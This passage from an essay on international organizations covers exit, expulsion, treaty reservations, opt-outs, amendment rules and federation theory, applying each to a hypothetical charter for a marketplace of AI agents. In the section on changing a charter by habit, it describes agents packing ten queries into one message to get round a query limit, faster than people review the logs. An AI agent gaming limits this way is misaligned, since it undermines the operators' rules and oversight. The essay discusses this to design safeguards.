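Two weeks before that exit took effect, President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 more bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The change is smaller than it looks. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and only a handful of them are on the list, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Some of the other bodies have no member states, including the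 United Nations University, which published their paper. For the UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding, according to IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities*. The United States kept its seats in the UN itself and the World Bank, where it has the most power.

Some of these departures may not last. The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Its third departure takes effect on December 31, 2026.

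### Expelling a member

The League of Nations expelled only one member, the Soviet Union, which invaded Finland on November 30, 1939. The League's Council voted for expulsion two weeks later, with seven of its fifteen members in favor and the rest abstaining or absent. The war went on until March 1940, when Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory.

Under Article 6 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly can expel a member that has "persistently violated" the Charter's principles, but only if the Security Council recommends it. The UN has never used the article, and any permanent member of the Council can veto its own expulsion or an ally's. In 1974 ten of the fifteen Council members voted to expel South Africa over apartheid, but Britain, France and the United States vetoed the proposal. The General Assembly then refused to seat South Africa's delegates. South Africa was still a member,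 so it could return to the Assembly in 1994, after apartheid had ended, without reapplying.

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, took away the Russian delegates' votes. In 2017 Russia stopped paying its contribution, about 7% of the organization's budget, and hinted that it might leave. The assembly restored their rights in 2019. Supporters argued that Russians would otherwise lose access to the European Court of Human Rights, while Ukraine considered the decision a surrender to blackmail.

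The Council of Europe expelled Russia within three weeks of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia had announced its withdrawal the day before the expulsion, but that would have taken effect only at the end of the year. The European Court of Human Rights could still rule on Russia's actions up to September 16, 2022, and more than 17,000 cases against Russia were pending on that date. Russians could not bring cases about later events, and Russia passed a law refusing to carry out the court's new judgments.

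Expulsion ends whatever influence the organization still has over the member that most needs restraining, and that member's citizens may lose the most. But if the member stays, it can obstruct the others, and its presence may suggest that the rules are optional. The case for keeping Russia in the Council of Europe was stronger in 2019, when Russia still paid compensation in many of the cases it lost, than in 2022.

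Suspension is meant to avoid the dilemma by removing a member's privileges but not its duties. It worked that way for South Africa, but a suspended member can also quit. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after military coups, and all three later formed their own alliance and left.

### When an operator threatens to leave

A right to leave stops the central authority from treating its members badly, but it also lets strong members demand favors by threatening to leave. Which effect is larger depends on what a member would lose by leaving.

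In the shared marketplace, company A runs 40 of the 50 agents and probably pays most of the fees. If a rival marketplace offers the same goods, A can threaten to leave unless it gets a higher query limit, and companies B and C may have to accept that. The threat is weak if A's agents need something that only this marketplace provides, such as its catalogue or a record of reliability that customers check. But then the marketplace could raise its fees or tighten its rules, and none of the three companies could leave to avoid the changes.

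The charter could let operators take their agents' records with them, so that B and C could leave too if the marketplace treated them unfairly. To limit A's leverage, it could require notice before an operator leaves and cap the share of fees that comes from any one operator. It could also let the marketplace keep a departing operator's deposit until the operator had settled all claims about its agents' conduct. The League set a similar condition but held no deposit from Japan.

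Other marketplaces and payment services could refuse agents whose operator has left with unpaid penalties. Existing states have similar leverage over a group that secedes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a group's right to leave a state from its right to recognition as a new one. New states want recognition because it brings trade, loans and a say in international rules, so existing states can attach conditions to it.

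Expelling A would protect the marketplace, but it would end any right to inspect A's agents, which would keep running elsewhere or might return under a new identity. It would be safer to suspend a dangerous agent's credentials and keep A as a member, with a duty to keep records and pay for damage. That would work only if A still needed something from the marketplace, since otherwise A could leave when its agent was suspended.

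## How far may members opt out of the rules?

A member that dislikes one rule may be able to stay if the other members exempt it from that rule. Treaties do this through reservations, which are statements a state makes when joining to exclude or change some of the terms as they apply to it. Exemptions bring in members that would otherwise stay out, but they also make the rules less uniform. With enough exemptions, a charter could have many members who are bound by few of its rules.

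### The Genocide Convention

The United Nations inherited its practice on reservations from the League of Nations. A state could join a treaty with a reservation only if no party to the treaty objected. The Genocide Convention of 1948 tested this practice. By the end of 1950, eight states, most of them in the Soviet bloc, had proposed 18 reservations to the convention, and several other states had objected. All eight had proposed reservations to Article IX, which lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice.

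The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a state could belong to the Genocide Convention while keeping a reservation that some parties accepted and others rejected. In its *Advisory Opinion on Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951), the court answered by seven votes to five that it could, as long as the reservation was compatible with the convention's "object and purpose". The majority reasoned that the parties shared a humanitarian aim and had no private advantages to balance against each other, so the drafters must have wanted as many members as possible. Excluding a state over a minor reservation would defeat that wish, but the drafters could not have meant to sacrifice the aim itself to attract members.

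The majority left each state to apply the test for itself. One party could therefore regard the reserving state as a member while another did not, which the majority conceded was a real disadvantage. Four of the dissenters argued in a joint opinion that treaties rest on consent and that existing law required every party to agree to a reservation.

The opinion did not settle whether the reservations to Article IX passed the test. In 2006 the court held that Rwanda's did, because a state that cannot be sued for genocide is still forbidden to commit it. In 2025 Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide in Darfur, and the court dismissed the case because the Emirates had made the same reservation. The legal scholar Michael Becker argues that the many early reservations to Article IX helped make the court's jurisdiction optional. The University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda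 to Sudan* (2025) replies that the existence of those reservations doesn't prove they are legal, and that their legality depends on how much the convention's purpose relies on Article IX.

### Who is bound by what?

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) turned the 1951 test into general rules, in Articles 19 to 23:

1. A state makes its reservation in writing when it signs or joins. It may not do so if the treaty forbids the reservation, allows only other ones, or has an object and purpose with which the reservation is incompatible.
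2. The other states normally have twelve months to object. Silence counts as acceptance.
3. The reserving state becomes a party as soon as one other state accepts the reservation.
4. Between the reserving state and a state that accepts, the reservation changes the treaty for both of them.
5. If a state objects, the treaty still applies between the two, except for the provisions that the reservation affects. The objecting state can also refuse to have any treaty relations with the reserving state, but it must make that clear.
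6. The other parties' duties to one another stay the same. The reserving state can withdraw its reservation at any time.

Suppose Northland, Eastland and Westland sign a treaty on chemical spills. One article requires each to warn the others of a spill, and the next sets a deadline of 24 hours. Northland joins with a reservation that changes the deadline to 72 hours. Eastland accepts it. Westland objects but still wants the treaty to apply.

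| | Duty to warn | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Northland and Eastland | Yes | 72 hours, in both directions |
| Northland and Westland | Yes | None |
| Eastland and Westland | Yes | 24 hours |

An objection works mostly as diplomatic pressure. Westland objected to Northland's longer deadline because it wanted faster warnings, but the objection leaves it with no deadline at all. Westland could refuse treaty relations with Northland altogether, but then Northland would not have to warn it of anything. If Northland had excluded the deadline instead of lengthening it, accepting and objecting would have had the same result.

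Two kinds of treaty follow stricter rules. If a small group of states joined on the condition that the whole treaty would apply among them, a reservation needs acceptance from all of them. If the treaty is the charter of an international organization, a reservation needs acceptance from the organization's competent body, unless the charter provides otherwise. Acceptance by a single body means that an applicant doesn't have to satisfy each member separately, and the members do not end up with a different set of rules for each pair.

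Reciprocity normally discourages reservations because a state that opts out of a duty also loses the matching right, as Northland loses the right to a quick warning. It does little to discourage reservations to human rights treaties, where a state's duties are mainly to the people in its own territory. If one state reserves the right to execute teenagers, its neighbors gain nothing worth having in return, and their own duties do not change.

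### When a reservation is invalid

The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent tribunal, but Switzerland declared on joining that it took this to mean only "ultimate control by the judiciary". In 1981 the police in Lausanne reported a student, Marlène Belilos, for joining a demonstration that had no permit. She said she had been in a café with her former husband, who confirmed it, but a municipal police board fined her 120 francs, and the Swiss courts would not fully re-examine the facts.

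In *Belilos v Switzerland (Application No. 10328/83)*, decided in 1988, the European Court of Human Rights treated Switzerland's declaration as a reservation and held it invalid. The declaration was too vague to show which disputes it covered or whether judges had to review the facts. Switzerland had also left out the summary of the relevant laws that the convention required. Its government argued that a summary would have meant listing provisions from 26 cantonal codes of criminal procedure and 26 of civil procedure, and hundreds of local rules.

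The judges then held that Switzerland was still a party, but without its reservation, because it plainly regarded itself as bound. This approach protects the treaty, but it can bind a state to a duty that it expressly declined. Some Swiss politicians were angry enough to propose leaving the convention, and the proposal failed in the upper house by one vote.

The guide in *Reservations to Treaties*, adopted in 2011 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, offers a compromise. An invalid reservation is void whether or not anyone objects. The state is presumed to remain a party without the reservation unless it shows that it never meant to join on those terms. It may also declare at any time that it does not intend to be bound without the reservation. If a body that monitors the treaty finds the reservation invalid, a state that wants out should say so within twelve months.

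### Opt-outs in the European Union

EU members negotiate their exemptions with one another and write them into the treaties. In June 1992 Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which needed every member's ratification. The other governments then agreed to exempt Denmark from the single currency, joint defense and parts of the cooperation on justice, and the Danes approved the treaty in a second referendum in May 1993. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Danish voters chose to give up the defense opt-out.

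Denmark's opt-out from the euro does little harm to the other members, and much of the disadvantage falls on Denmark itself. The Danish central bank keeps the krone's value close to the euro's, so it usually follows the European Central Bank's interest rates but has no vote on them.

EU members that want to go further than the rest can use enhanced cooperation, a procedure for making laws that apply only to those taking part. At least nine must join, the Council must find that the whole union cannot reach the goal within a reasonable time, and the others must be free to join later. Twenty-five members used it in 2011 to begin creating a common patent after disputes over languages had blocked an EU-wide one. Eleven members got permission in 2013 to design a tax on financial transactions, but their plan would also have taxed some trades by banks in countries that had not joined. Britain's court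 challenge failed because no tax existed yet. The participants had still not agreed on one a decade later.

### Canada's notwithstanding clause

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets a province exempt a law from certain rights, including freedom of religion and equality, without anyone else's consent. The provincial legislature must declare that the law applies "notwithstanding" those rights, and the declaration expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. Several premiers feared that judges would gain too much power over provincial laws, and the clause helped persuade every province except Quebec to accept the charter in 1981.

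In 2019 Quebec passed Bill 21, which prohibits some public employees, including teachers, from wearing religious symbols at work. Quebec invoked the notwithstanding clause, section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, before any court had ruled on the law. In *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)*, decided on November 27, 2026, six of the seven Supreme Court of Canada judges held that Quebec had used the clause validly. A legislature does not have to wait for a court ruling or show that it has a good reason. All seven judges found that the law's ban on face coverings could not apply to members of Quebec's legislature, because section 33 cannot override democratic rights.

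The judges were less clear about whether a court may still declare that a law protected by the notwithstanding clause violates rights, which would leave the law in force but might embarrass the government. By CBA National Magazine's count in *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026), they split four to three in favor of allowing such declarations. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that this is binding, because only one of the four directly addressed the question. A Saskatchewan case before nine judges in March 2027 may settle it. Mach (2026), in *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, reports that lawyers already expect more challenges to laws that use the clause.

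### Optional agreements in world trade

World trade rules have moved from optional agreements to a single mandatory package and partly back again. In 1979, negotiations under GATT, the WTO's predecessor, produced nine agreements, often called codes, on subjects such as subsidies and technical standards. Each bound only the countries that signed it, and most developing countries signed few or none.

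The codes caused disputes about who should benefit from them. GATT required each member to give every other member its best terms, so countries outside a code could claim its advantages without accepting its duties. In the subsidies code, the United States agreed to prove that subsidized imports had harmed its industry before taxing them, but it applied this test only to imports from countries that had made commitments of their own. India objected in 1980, and the two countries settled.

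The founders of the WTO ended most of members' freedom to opt out. From 1995, members had to accept nearly all the agreements as one package. The United States and the European Community also left the old GATT, so a country that refused the package would lose its existing rights in the two largest markets. The package produced broad membership and common duties, but the threat of losing those rights made it very hard for smaller economies to refuse.

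A package is also hard to extend because any member can hold up all of it. The next general round of talks began in 2001 and stalled, and groups of members returned to negotiating among themselves. More than 120 members backed an agreement to make foreign investment easier, but India and South Africa blocked its addition to the WTO's rules in 2024. India argued that a group should not be able to change the organization's agenda without every member's consent.

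### Many members or strict duties?

Suppose ten states share a polluted lake. The most willing would cut its waste by 10 tonnes a year, the next by 9, and so on down to 1. A single rule that all ten accept can require only 1 tonne each, for a total of 10 tonnes. The five most willing states could agree to cut 6 tonnes each, for a total of 30 tonnes.

With individual exemptions, all ten states could join and each could do as much as it was willing to, for a total of 55 tonnes. But each would have a reason to understate its limit. If every state reported only half its real limit, the total would be 27.5 tonnes, less than the five would achieve without the others.

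The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom studied this trade-off between a treaty's breadth (how many states join) and its depth (how much it changes what they would otherwise do). They argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little change in their behavior. Deeper commitments make cheating more rewarding, so treaties that contain them need stronger enforcement. In 1998 they proposed starting with a few committed states and admitting others as their preferences moved closer. In their model, this often produces deeper cooperation than starting with everyone. The EU's growth from six members fits this fairly well. The approach is weaker where an outsider can undo the members' work. It also requires latecomers to accept rules they did not help write.

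### Do reservations hollow out human rights treaties?

Some reservations are so broad that it is hard to tell what the state has promised. Saudi Arabia joined the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000 but refused any duty that conflicts with Islamic law, without listing those duties. Several European states objected, but Saudi Arabia remained a party.

The number of reservations is a poor measure of sincerity. North Korea joined the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1981 without reservations, while the United States attached five when it ratified in 1992. Eric Neumayer found in *Qualified Ratification* (2007) that liberal democracies qualify their commitments to human rights treaties more than other states do. One explanation is that they take the duties seriously. A government that expects its courts and voters to hold it to a treaty has more reason to check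 every clause and attach reservations than one that plans to ignore the treaty.

*Reserving Rights* (2020), by Kelebogile Zvobgo, Wayne Sandholtz and Suzie Mulesky, puts less weight on the type of government. They coded reservations to ten human rights treaties paragraph by paragraph and found that states enter more reservations to demanding provisions, which set strong, precise duties and require domestic action. Both findings suggest that many states enter reservations because they expect a treaty to matter, but neither shows how people fare afterwards. Even a sincere reservation can remove the duty that would have changed a state's conduct.

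### Exemptions in an agent charter

Opt-outs bring in members that would otherwise stay out, but the same rules then no longer apply to everyone. They work best when one member's exemption does not harm the others. Article 41 of the United Nations convention sets a similar condition for side agreements. Some parties may change a treaty among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit it, the other parties keep their rights and can still perform their duties, and the change does not defeat the treaty's purpose.

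Suppose the shared marketplace requires operators to file activity logs in one format, but company B wants to keep using its own format. The marketplace can convert B's logs and charge B for the work. Companies A and C lose nothing, and B might not have joined the marketplace otherwise.

Reciprocity would not solve the problems caused by an exemption from the rule against deceiving other agents. If A's agents may misstate prices, every other agent has to check their offers, and letting B's and C's agents lie to A's in return would only add to the checking. False prices could also enter records that B and C rely on when they trade with each other. The charter should therefore list the rules that allow no exemption, including honesty toward other agents and the duty to appear before the adjudicator. An operator exempt from the duty to appear could remain formally bound by every other rule and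 never have to answer for breaking one, as the reservations to Article IX allow.

Software can manage harmless exemptions more easily than diplomats can. If each of the 50 agents were a member, there would be 1,225 pairs whose terms might differ, but an agent could look up the terms before each deal. The exemptions would have to be precise enough for a program to apply, unlike Switzerland's. They could also expire every six months, since an operator may have changed the model behind its agents by then. Each operator could declare on joining whether it would stay if the adjudicator voided its exemption, which would avoid the argument that followed *Belilos*.

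Some exemptions would hurt operator A's own customers but not the other operators, much as Bill 21 restricts teachers in Quebec but has little effect on the other provinces. B and C would have no reason to object to these exemptions, so the charter would have to let customers or a regulator object instead.

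## How do charters change when amendment needs nearly everyone's consent?

An exemption frees one member from a rule but leaves it in place for the others. Changing the rule for everyone is harder. Founders usually make charters difficult to amend, and many have given every member, or every powerful one, a veto over amendments. The veto protects members from duties they never accepted, but it makes the founders' mistakes hard to correct.

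### Two import duties

Article XIII of the *Articles of Confederation (1777)* (National Archives) allowed no change unless Congress agreed and every state legislature confirmed it. Congress proposed its first amendment in February 1781, before the Articles had taken effect, seeking a 5% duty on imports to pay its war debts. At the time, Congress depended on requisitions that the states often ignored. The request was modest compared with a motion Congress had just rejected, which would also have let it supervise the states' trade rules (Ruppert, 2015, *Coercive Powers Amendment*).

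Rhode Island's lower house rejected the duty unanimously on November 1, 1782. According to *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (2023), by CSAC, a research center at the University of Wisconsin, some Rhode Islanders feared that the duty would make Congress independent of the states, and others did not want the union to pay full value on debt that speculators had bought cheaply. No other legislature had refused, though Virginia then withdrew its consent. The next year, Congress assigned Rhode Island only 2.2% of a separate set of payments.

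Congress tried again in April 1783 with concessions, described in CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024). The duty would end after 25 years, and the states would appoint the collectors, although only Congress could dismiss them. Rhode Island accepted this version in 1786, but New York blocked it.

New York had accepted the 1781 duty while British troops held its harbor. By the time it considered the new duty, it was taxing the harbor's imports itself. Johnson's *Impost Begat Convention* puts that tax at between a third and more than half of the state's revenue. People in New Jersey and Connecticut paid part of it because their goods came through the port. New York would accept the federal duty only if the state collected it and could pay Congress in state paper money, which Congress could not use to repay Dutch lenders. Congress treated these terms as a refusal.

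Each of the two states accepted the duty that the other blocked. Johnson argues that a federal duty would have let the Articles survive with minor changes. He admits this is speculation, but Hamilton also thought the "Impost begat Convention". If they are right, the unanimity rule prevented a small amendment to the Articles and led to their complete replacement.

### Nine states instead of thirteen

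Congress called the 1787 Convention only to revise the Articles of Confederation, and expected the states to confirm any changes. Rhode Island did not send delegates, so a new constitution that needed approval from all thirteen states had little chance of being adopted.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Ratification Clause* describes how the delegates looked for a ratification threshold below all thirteen states. James Wilson of Pennsylvania proposed seven states, and Roger Sherman of Connecticut wanted at least ten. Edmund Randolph of Virginia suggested nine, a familiar number because Congress already needed nine votes for its most important decisions. Only Maryland voted to require all thirteen. Ten lost by seven states to four, and nine passed by eight to three. The Independence Institute, a think tank, points out that any nine states would have contained a majority of the people. Even the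 nine smallest had 33 of the 65 seats that the Constitution first assigned in the House of Representatives, a rough measure of population.

The delegates made two other changes. Specially elected conventions would decide whether to ratify, instead of state legislatures, which stood to lose power. The Constitution would also bind only the states that ratified it. A state that refused could no longer stop the others and would be outside the union. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

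### Was it lawful?

The adoption of the US Constitution violated Article XIII of the Articles of Confederation, which required Congress to approve any change and every state legislature to confirm it. Congress sent the Constitution to the states without approving it, and the legislatures never confirmed it. The young John Quincy Adams called the procedure "an open and bare-faced violation of the most sacred engagements".

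In *The Federalist 43*, James Madison gave two justifications for replacing the Articles of Confederation without every state's consent. The first was necessity: political institutions exist for the safety and happiness of society and must give way to them. The second came from treaty law, under which a breach by one party allows the others to treat the whole agreement as void, and the states had breached the Articles many times. The legal scholar Akhil Amar relies on the breach argument to defend the replacement as legal. Bruce Ackerman and Neal Katyal reply that Madison failed to persuade the other framers of it. The argument would also make almost any exit legal, because a member that wants to leave a union can nearly always find a breach. South Carolina used the same reasoning to justify seceding in 1860.

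Rakove, in *The Super-Legality of the Constitution*, accepts that the framers broke the amendment rule but doubts that "illegal" is the right word. State legislatures chose the delegates, Congress forwarded their draft, and every legislature except Rhode Island's agreed to call a convention. He adds that the Articles rested only on acts of legislatures, which later legislatures could arguably override, while the Constitution would rest on the people's direct consent. This explains well why Americans came to accept the Constitution as supreme law, but it is less convincing as a reason why Rhode Island had lost the veto it was promised.

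### Five amendment rules

| | Who must agree | Amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Articles of Confederation | Congress and all 13 state legislatures | None in eight years |
| US Constitution, Article V | Usually two thirds of each house of Congress, then three quarters of the states | 27 since 1789 |
| UN Charter, Article 108 | Two thirds of the General Assembly, then two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | Three, in force in 1965, 1968 and 1973 |
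| EU treaties | Every member government, then ratification by every member | Five major revisions from 1986 to 2007, and some smaller ones |
| WTO agreements | Consensus in practice, then acceptance by two thirds of the members for most rules | Three, on drug patents and customs procedures (2017) and fishing subsidies (2025) |

EU governments have repeatedly revised their treaties under a rule that, like the one in the Articles of Confederation, requires every member's consent. They negotiated large packages that gave each government something it wanted, and they allowed opt-outs like Denmark's. After French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed constitution in 2005, the governments put much of it into an ordinary treaty two years later.

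The UN Charter's most important amendment enlarged the Security Council from eleven seats to fifteen (United Nations, *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*). In the General Assembly's December 1963 vote, France and the Soviet Union opposed it, Britain and the United States abstained, and China was the only permanent member in favor. Yet all five had ratified it by August 1965, because none wanted to be the one that defied the many newly independent states. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, calls the prospect of amending the Charter bleak but argues that a conference of all members could put similar pressure on the five today. The 1963 vote supports that argument only partly, because the new seats diluted the permanent members' influence slightly and left their veto unchanged.

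### How unanimity fails as a union grows

Suppose each member has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, and no member's decision affects another's. The chance that all *n* members accept is 0.95ⁿ.

| | 13 members | 27 members | 193 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must agree | 51% | 25% | 0.005% |
| Three quarters must agree | 99.7% | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Suppose each member of a union is 95% likely to agree to an amendment, independently of the others. A union of 13 would then have about a 51% chance of unanimity. For a union of 193 to have the same chance, each member would have to be 99.7% likely to agree. The UN's rule instead requires a two-thirds majority that includes all five permanent members. If each member were 95% likely to agree, the two-thirds majority would be almost certain, so the chance of success would be about 77%, the chance that all five permanent members agree.

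In practice, members' decisions are not independent, which can make unanimity easier or harder to reach. Members often have similar interests, and if they all thought exactly alike, the chance of unanimity would be 95% in a union of any size. Drafters can also change a proposal to satisfy doubters, or compensate those who would lose from it. But a member whose consent is required can withhold it to win concessions even when it likes the proposal, and the last member to agree can demand the most.

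Refusals are also not random. Anyone who knew where New York's revenue came from could have predicted its position in 1786. A larger union is more likely to include at least one member that profits from the existing rule, as New York did, so unanimity gets harder as membership grows, even if the table's percentages are too precise.

### Changing the UN without amending it

Article 23 of the UN Charter still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members of the Security Council. But the government in Beijing has held China's seat since a General Assembly vote in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991 by sending a letter to which no member objected.

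The UN Security Council's veto changed through practice, without an amendment to the Charter. Article 27 requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members" for non-procedural decisions, and on an ordinary reading, a member that abstains does not concur. In April 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Franco's Spain, and the Council treated the resolution as passed. Other permanent members later abstained in the same way.

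South Africa challenged the practice after the Council asked the International Court of Justice about the country's continued rule over Namibia. Britain and the Soviet Union had abstained, so South Africa argued that the request was invalid. The court disagreed in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*. It found that Council members had consistently treated abstention as no obstacle to adopting a resolution, and that UN members had generally accepted this. The practice had also continued after 1965, when UN members amended Article 27 for other reasons and could have clarified the rule on abstention.

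The new reading had large effects. Under the literal reading, China's abstention in 1990 would have blocked the Council from authorizing force against Iraq. The new reading spread easily because it let all five permanent members allow a resolution to pass without endorsing it.

A second change was much more controversial. In June 1950 the Council could support South Korea only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. After he returned, the United States and its allies persuaded the General Assembly to pass the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets the Assembly meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including force, when a veto stops the Council from acting. The Soviet Union considered this a violation of the Charter. In 1956 Britain and France, which had sponsored the resolution, attacked Egypt and vetoed action in the Council, and the Assembly used the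 procedure against them. To supervise the ceasefire, it then created the first armed UN peacekeeping force, although the Charter does not mention peacekeeping.

This led France and the Soviet Union to refuse to pay for UN missions in the Middle East and the Congo. Opponents argued that such missions were coercive and therefore belonged to the Security Council. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice rejected this argument by nine votes to five. It reasoned that the Council had primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace, and that these missions were not enforcement against a state. It also presumed that an action serving one of the UN's stated purposes was within the UN's powers.

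The members that had to pay, not the judges, finally decided how far the practice could go. Under Article 19, a member that owes two years' contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. The Soviet Union reached that point in 1964, and members avoided a confrontation by holding almost no votes for a whole session. In August 1965 the United States stopped trying to enforce the rule and reserved the right to withhold its own contributions. Peacekeeping survived, but since then the Security Council has authorized the missions, as the objectors had wanted.

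### An unwritten veto in Europe

European governments made a decision rule stricter in practice than in the treaty text. Under the 1957 treaty, the Council of Ministers would decide more questions by majority vote from January 1966. France objected, and was also in dispute with the other members over farm funding, so it boycotted the Council for half a year. In the Luxembourg compromise, which ended the boycott, the six governments promised more discussion when a member's "very important interests" were at stake. France declared that discussion must continue until everyone agreed. The other five did not accept this, and all six recorded their disagreement.

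Nobody amended the treaty, but for more than fifteen years governments rarely outvoted one another. The habit weakened in 1982, when Britain tried to block an increase in farm prices and the other members voted for the increase anyway. In the following years, governments wanted a single market and started voting more often. A rule that exists only in practice can therefore disappear when the practice changes, and a member that relied on it has no text to cite.

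The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives practice a limited legal role. Article 31 requires interpreters to consider later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties". The acceptance of abstentions meets that test much better than Uniting for Peace, which several members opposed from the start. The convention's drafters also proposed an article that would have let practice modify a treaty, but states deleted it in 1968 because they worried that officials could change a treaty without their parliaments' consent. Still, if "concurring" can include abstaining, it is hard to separate interpreting a treaty from modifying it.

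### Ackerman and his critics

Bruce Ackerman argues that Americans have also made fundamental constitutional changes outside the amendment rule. As Rakove summarizes his theory, they did so at the founding, after the Civil War, and during the New Deal of the 1930s. Each time, a movement announced its aims, made proposals, overcame resistance from existing institutions, and won enough public support to make the change legitimate. The New Deal is the clearest example because it produced no amendment on the central question. The Supreme Court had struck down several of President Roosevelt's economic laws, but after he won the 1936 election by a landslide, it began to uphold such laws under the same text.

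Rakove objects that Ackerman uses the founding to justify later changes that were quite different. In 1788 voters chose delegates to accept or reject a written document, and nothing comparable happened in the 1930s. Ackerman's theory also does not make clear who decides that the people have spoken, which in 1937 was in effect decided by the judges.

*The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* offers a way to narrow the disagreement by distinguishing the Constitution's text from its meaning in practice. Nearly all constitutional lawyers accept that the text can change only through Article V, but many also think that its meaning in practice changes without amendment. Too few states ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have banned sex discrimination by government, by its 1982 deadline, but the Supreme Court was by then already striking down many laws that discriminated by sex under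 a clause adopted in 1868.

### Does the amendment rule matter?

In 1994 the political scientist Donald Lutz scored how hard it was to amend the constitutions of American states and about thirty countries. Those that were harder to amend had fewer amendments, and longer ones had more. He also proposed that when a constitution lasts a long time with few amendments, judges are probably doing much of the revising.

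In 2015, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton questioned how much the formal amendment procedure matters. They found that the standard measures of amendment difficulty agreed poorly with one another, and that a country's amendment rate under its previous constitution predicted its current rate better than the formal rule did. They attribute this to an amendment culture, a shared attitude toward changing the constitution. The earlier rate could also reflect other lasting features of a country, such as a dominant party. Few national constitutions have a rule as strict as Article XIII, so the finding is weak evidence of what happens when one member out of thirteen, or out of 193, can block any amendment.

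*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), an earlier book by the same two researchers and Zachary Elkins, puts the median lifespan of national constitutions since 1789 at about 19 years. Jefferson had proposed in 1789 that every constitution expire after 19 years so that each generation could choose its own. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, up to a point, as did those that were more detailed and involved more groups. The finding about amendment fits what happened to the Articles of Confederation, though stable countries may find it easier both to amend a constitution and to keep it.

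When members cannot amend a text, they either replace it or change what it means in practice. The second route favors whoever controls the practice, which at the UN was mostly the permanent members and the largest contributors, and in the United States was often the judges.

### Changing an agent charter by habit

Suppose all three operators in the shared marketplace must agree to any change to its charter, and company B refuses to raise the limit of 1,000 queries an hour. Company A's agents start packing ten questions into one message, which the gateway counts as a single query. Other agents copy them, and the limit is soon ten times higher in practice, although nobody has amended the charter.

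The marketplace could also do this by changing what its gateway counts. If 35 of the 50 agents run on one developer's models, an update to those models could change overnight how most of the agents read a rule. Agreement among those 35 would also be weak evidence that the reading is sensible, because their judgments are far from independent.

Agents would also reinterpret their charter quickly. The UN's practice on abstention was 25 years old when the court endorsed it, and the Security Council has passed fewer than 3,000 resolutions. The three operators' agents are allowed to send 72,000 messages a day, so a new reading could be thoroughly established before any person had looked at the logs.

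The charter could borrow the Vienna Convention's test and recognize only practice that the operators have accepted. The marketplace would publish each new reading of the charter that its gateway applied, and the reading would lapse after 30 days unless the operators confirmed it. Confirming a reading should require the same vote as passing an amendment. If two operators could approve a reading but all three had to approve an amendment, A would present every amendment as a reading.

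Two votes out of three might be enough for most changes, including changes to the query limit. Unanimity could then be required only for changing a few rules, such as each operator's right to vote. Article V of the US Constitution similarly lets three quarters of the states change almost anything, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

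## Why do federations form and hold together, and would AI agents have the same reasons?

A charter that is hard to amend can still fail if its members stop wanting a union. No outside authority enforces the bargain, so a lasting charter has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by obeying it, given what the others will do. Political scientists have tried to explain why states enter such bargains and why they stay.

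### Riker's bargain

The best-known theory of how federations form comes from *Federalism* (1964), by the American political scientist William Riker. He treated each federation as a bargain between politicians. Those who propose it want to expand the territory they control without conquest, usually to meet a military or diplomatic threat or to prepare for aggression of their own. Those who accept it give up some independence in return for protection from the threat or a part in the aggression. Riker thought no federation formed unless both sides had such a reason.

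The American founding is a good example of a federation formed under outside threat. In 1787 Britain still held forts on American territory, Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American trade, and Congress could not pay for a proper army. Nigeria is a poor example, though Riker explained its federation of 1954 as a response to the ambitions of Kwame Nkrumah, the leader of nearby Ghana. Both countries were still under British rule at the time, and if a threat that remote counts, almost any federation could be explained this way.

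In 1975 Riker predicted that the European Community would not become a federation unless a significant threat appeared. Wikisum's *Riker*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, calls the prediction "flat wrong" because integration advanced after the Soviet threat had gone. That judgment is too harsh, since the European Union still has no army and gets most of its money through its member governments. But economic motives led Europe to integrate much further than Riker expected.

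Wikisum also objects that Riker should have checked whether federations always form when his conditions are met. Riker claimed only that the conditions were necessary, so the objection does not refute him. It does show a limit of his theory, which does not explain why many threatened states have instead formed alliances such as NATO and kept their independence.

### Why not just sign a treaty?

*Federations* (Rector 2009) explains that a looser arrangement, such as an alliance or customs union, can leave one partner open to extortion by another, so the vulnerable state refuses to join until the others offer a federal constitution.

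Suppose a small state signs a customs treaty and builds its only railway to a neighbor's port. The neighbor can then demand higher port fees, because the railway has no other use. Under a federal constitution, a common legislature would set the fees, courts would enforce them, and the neighbor could not easily withdraw.

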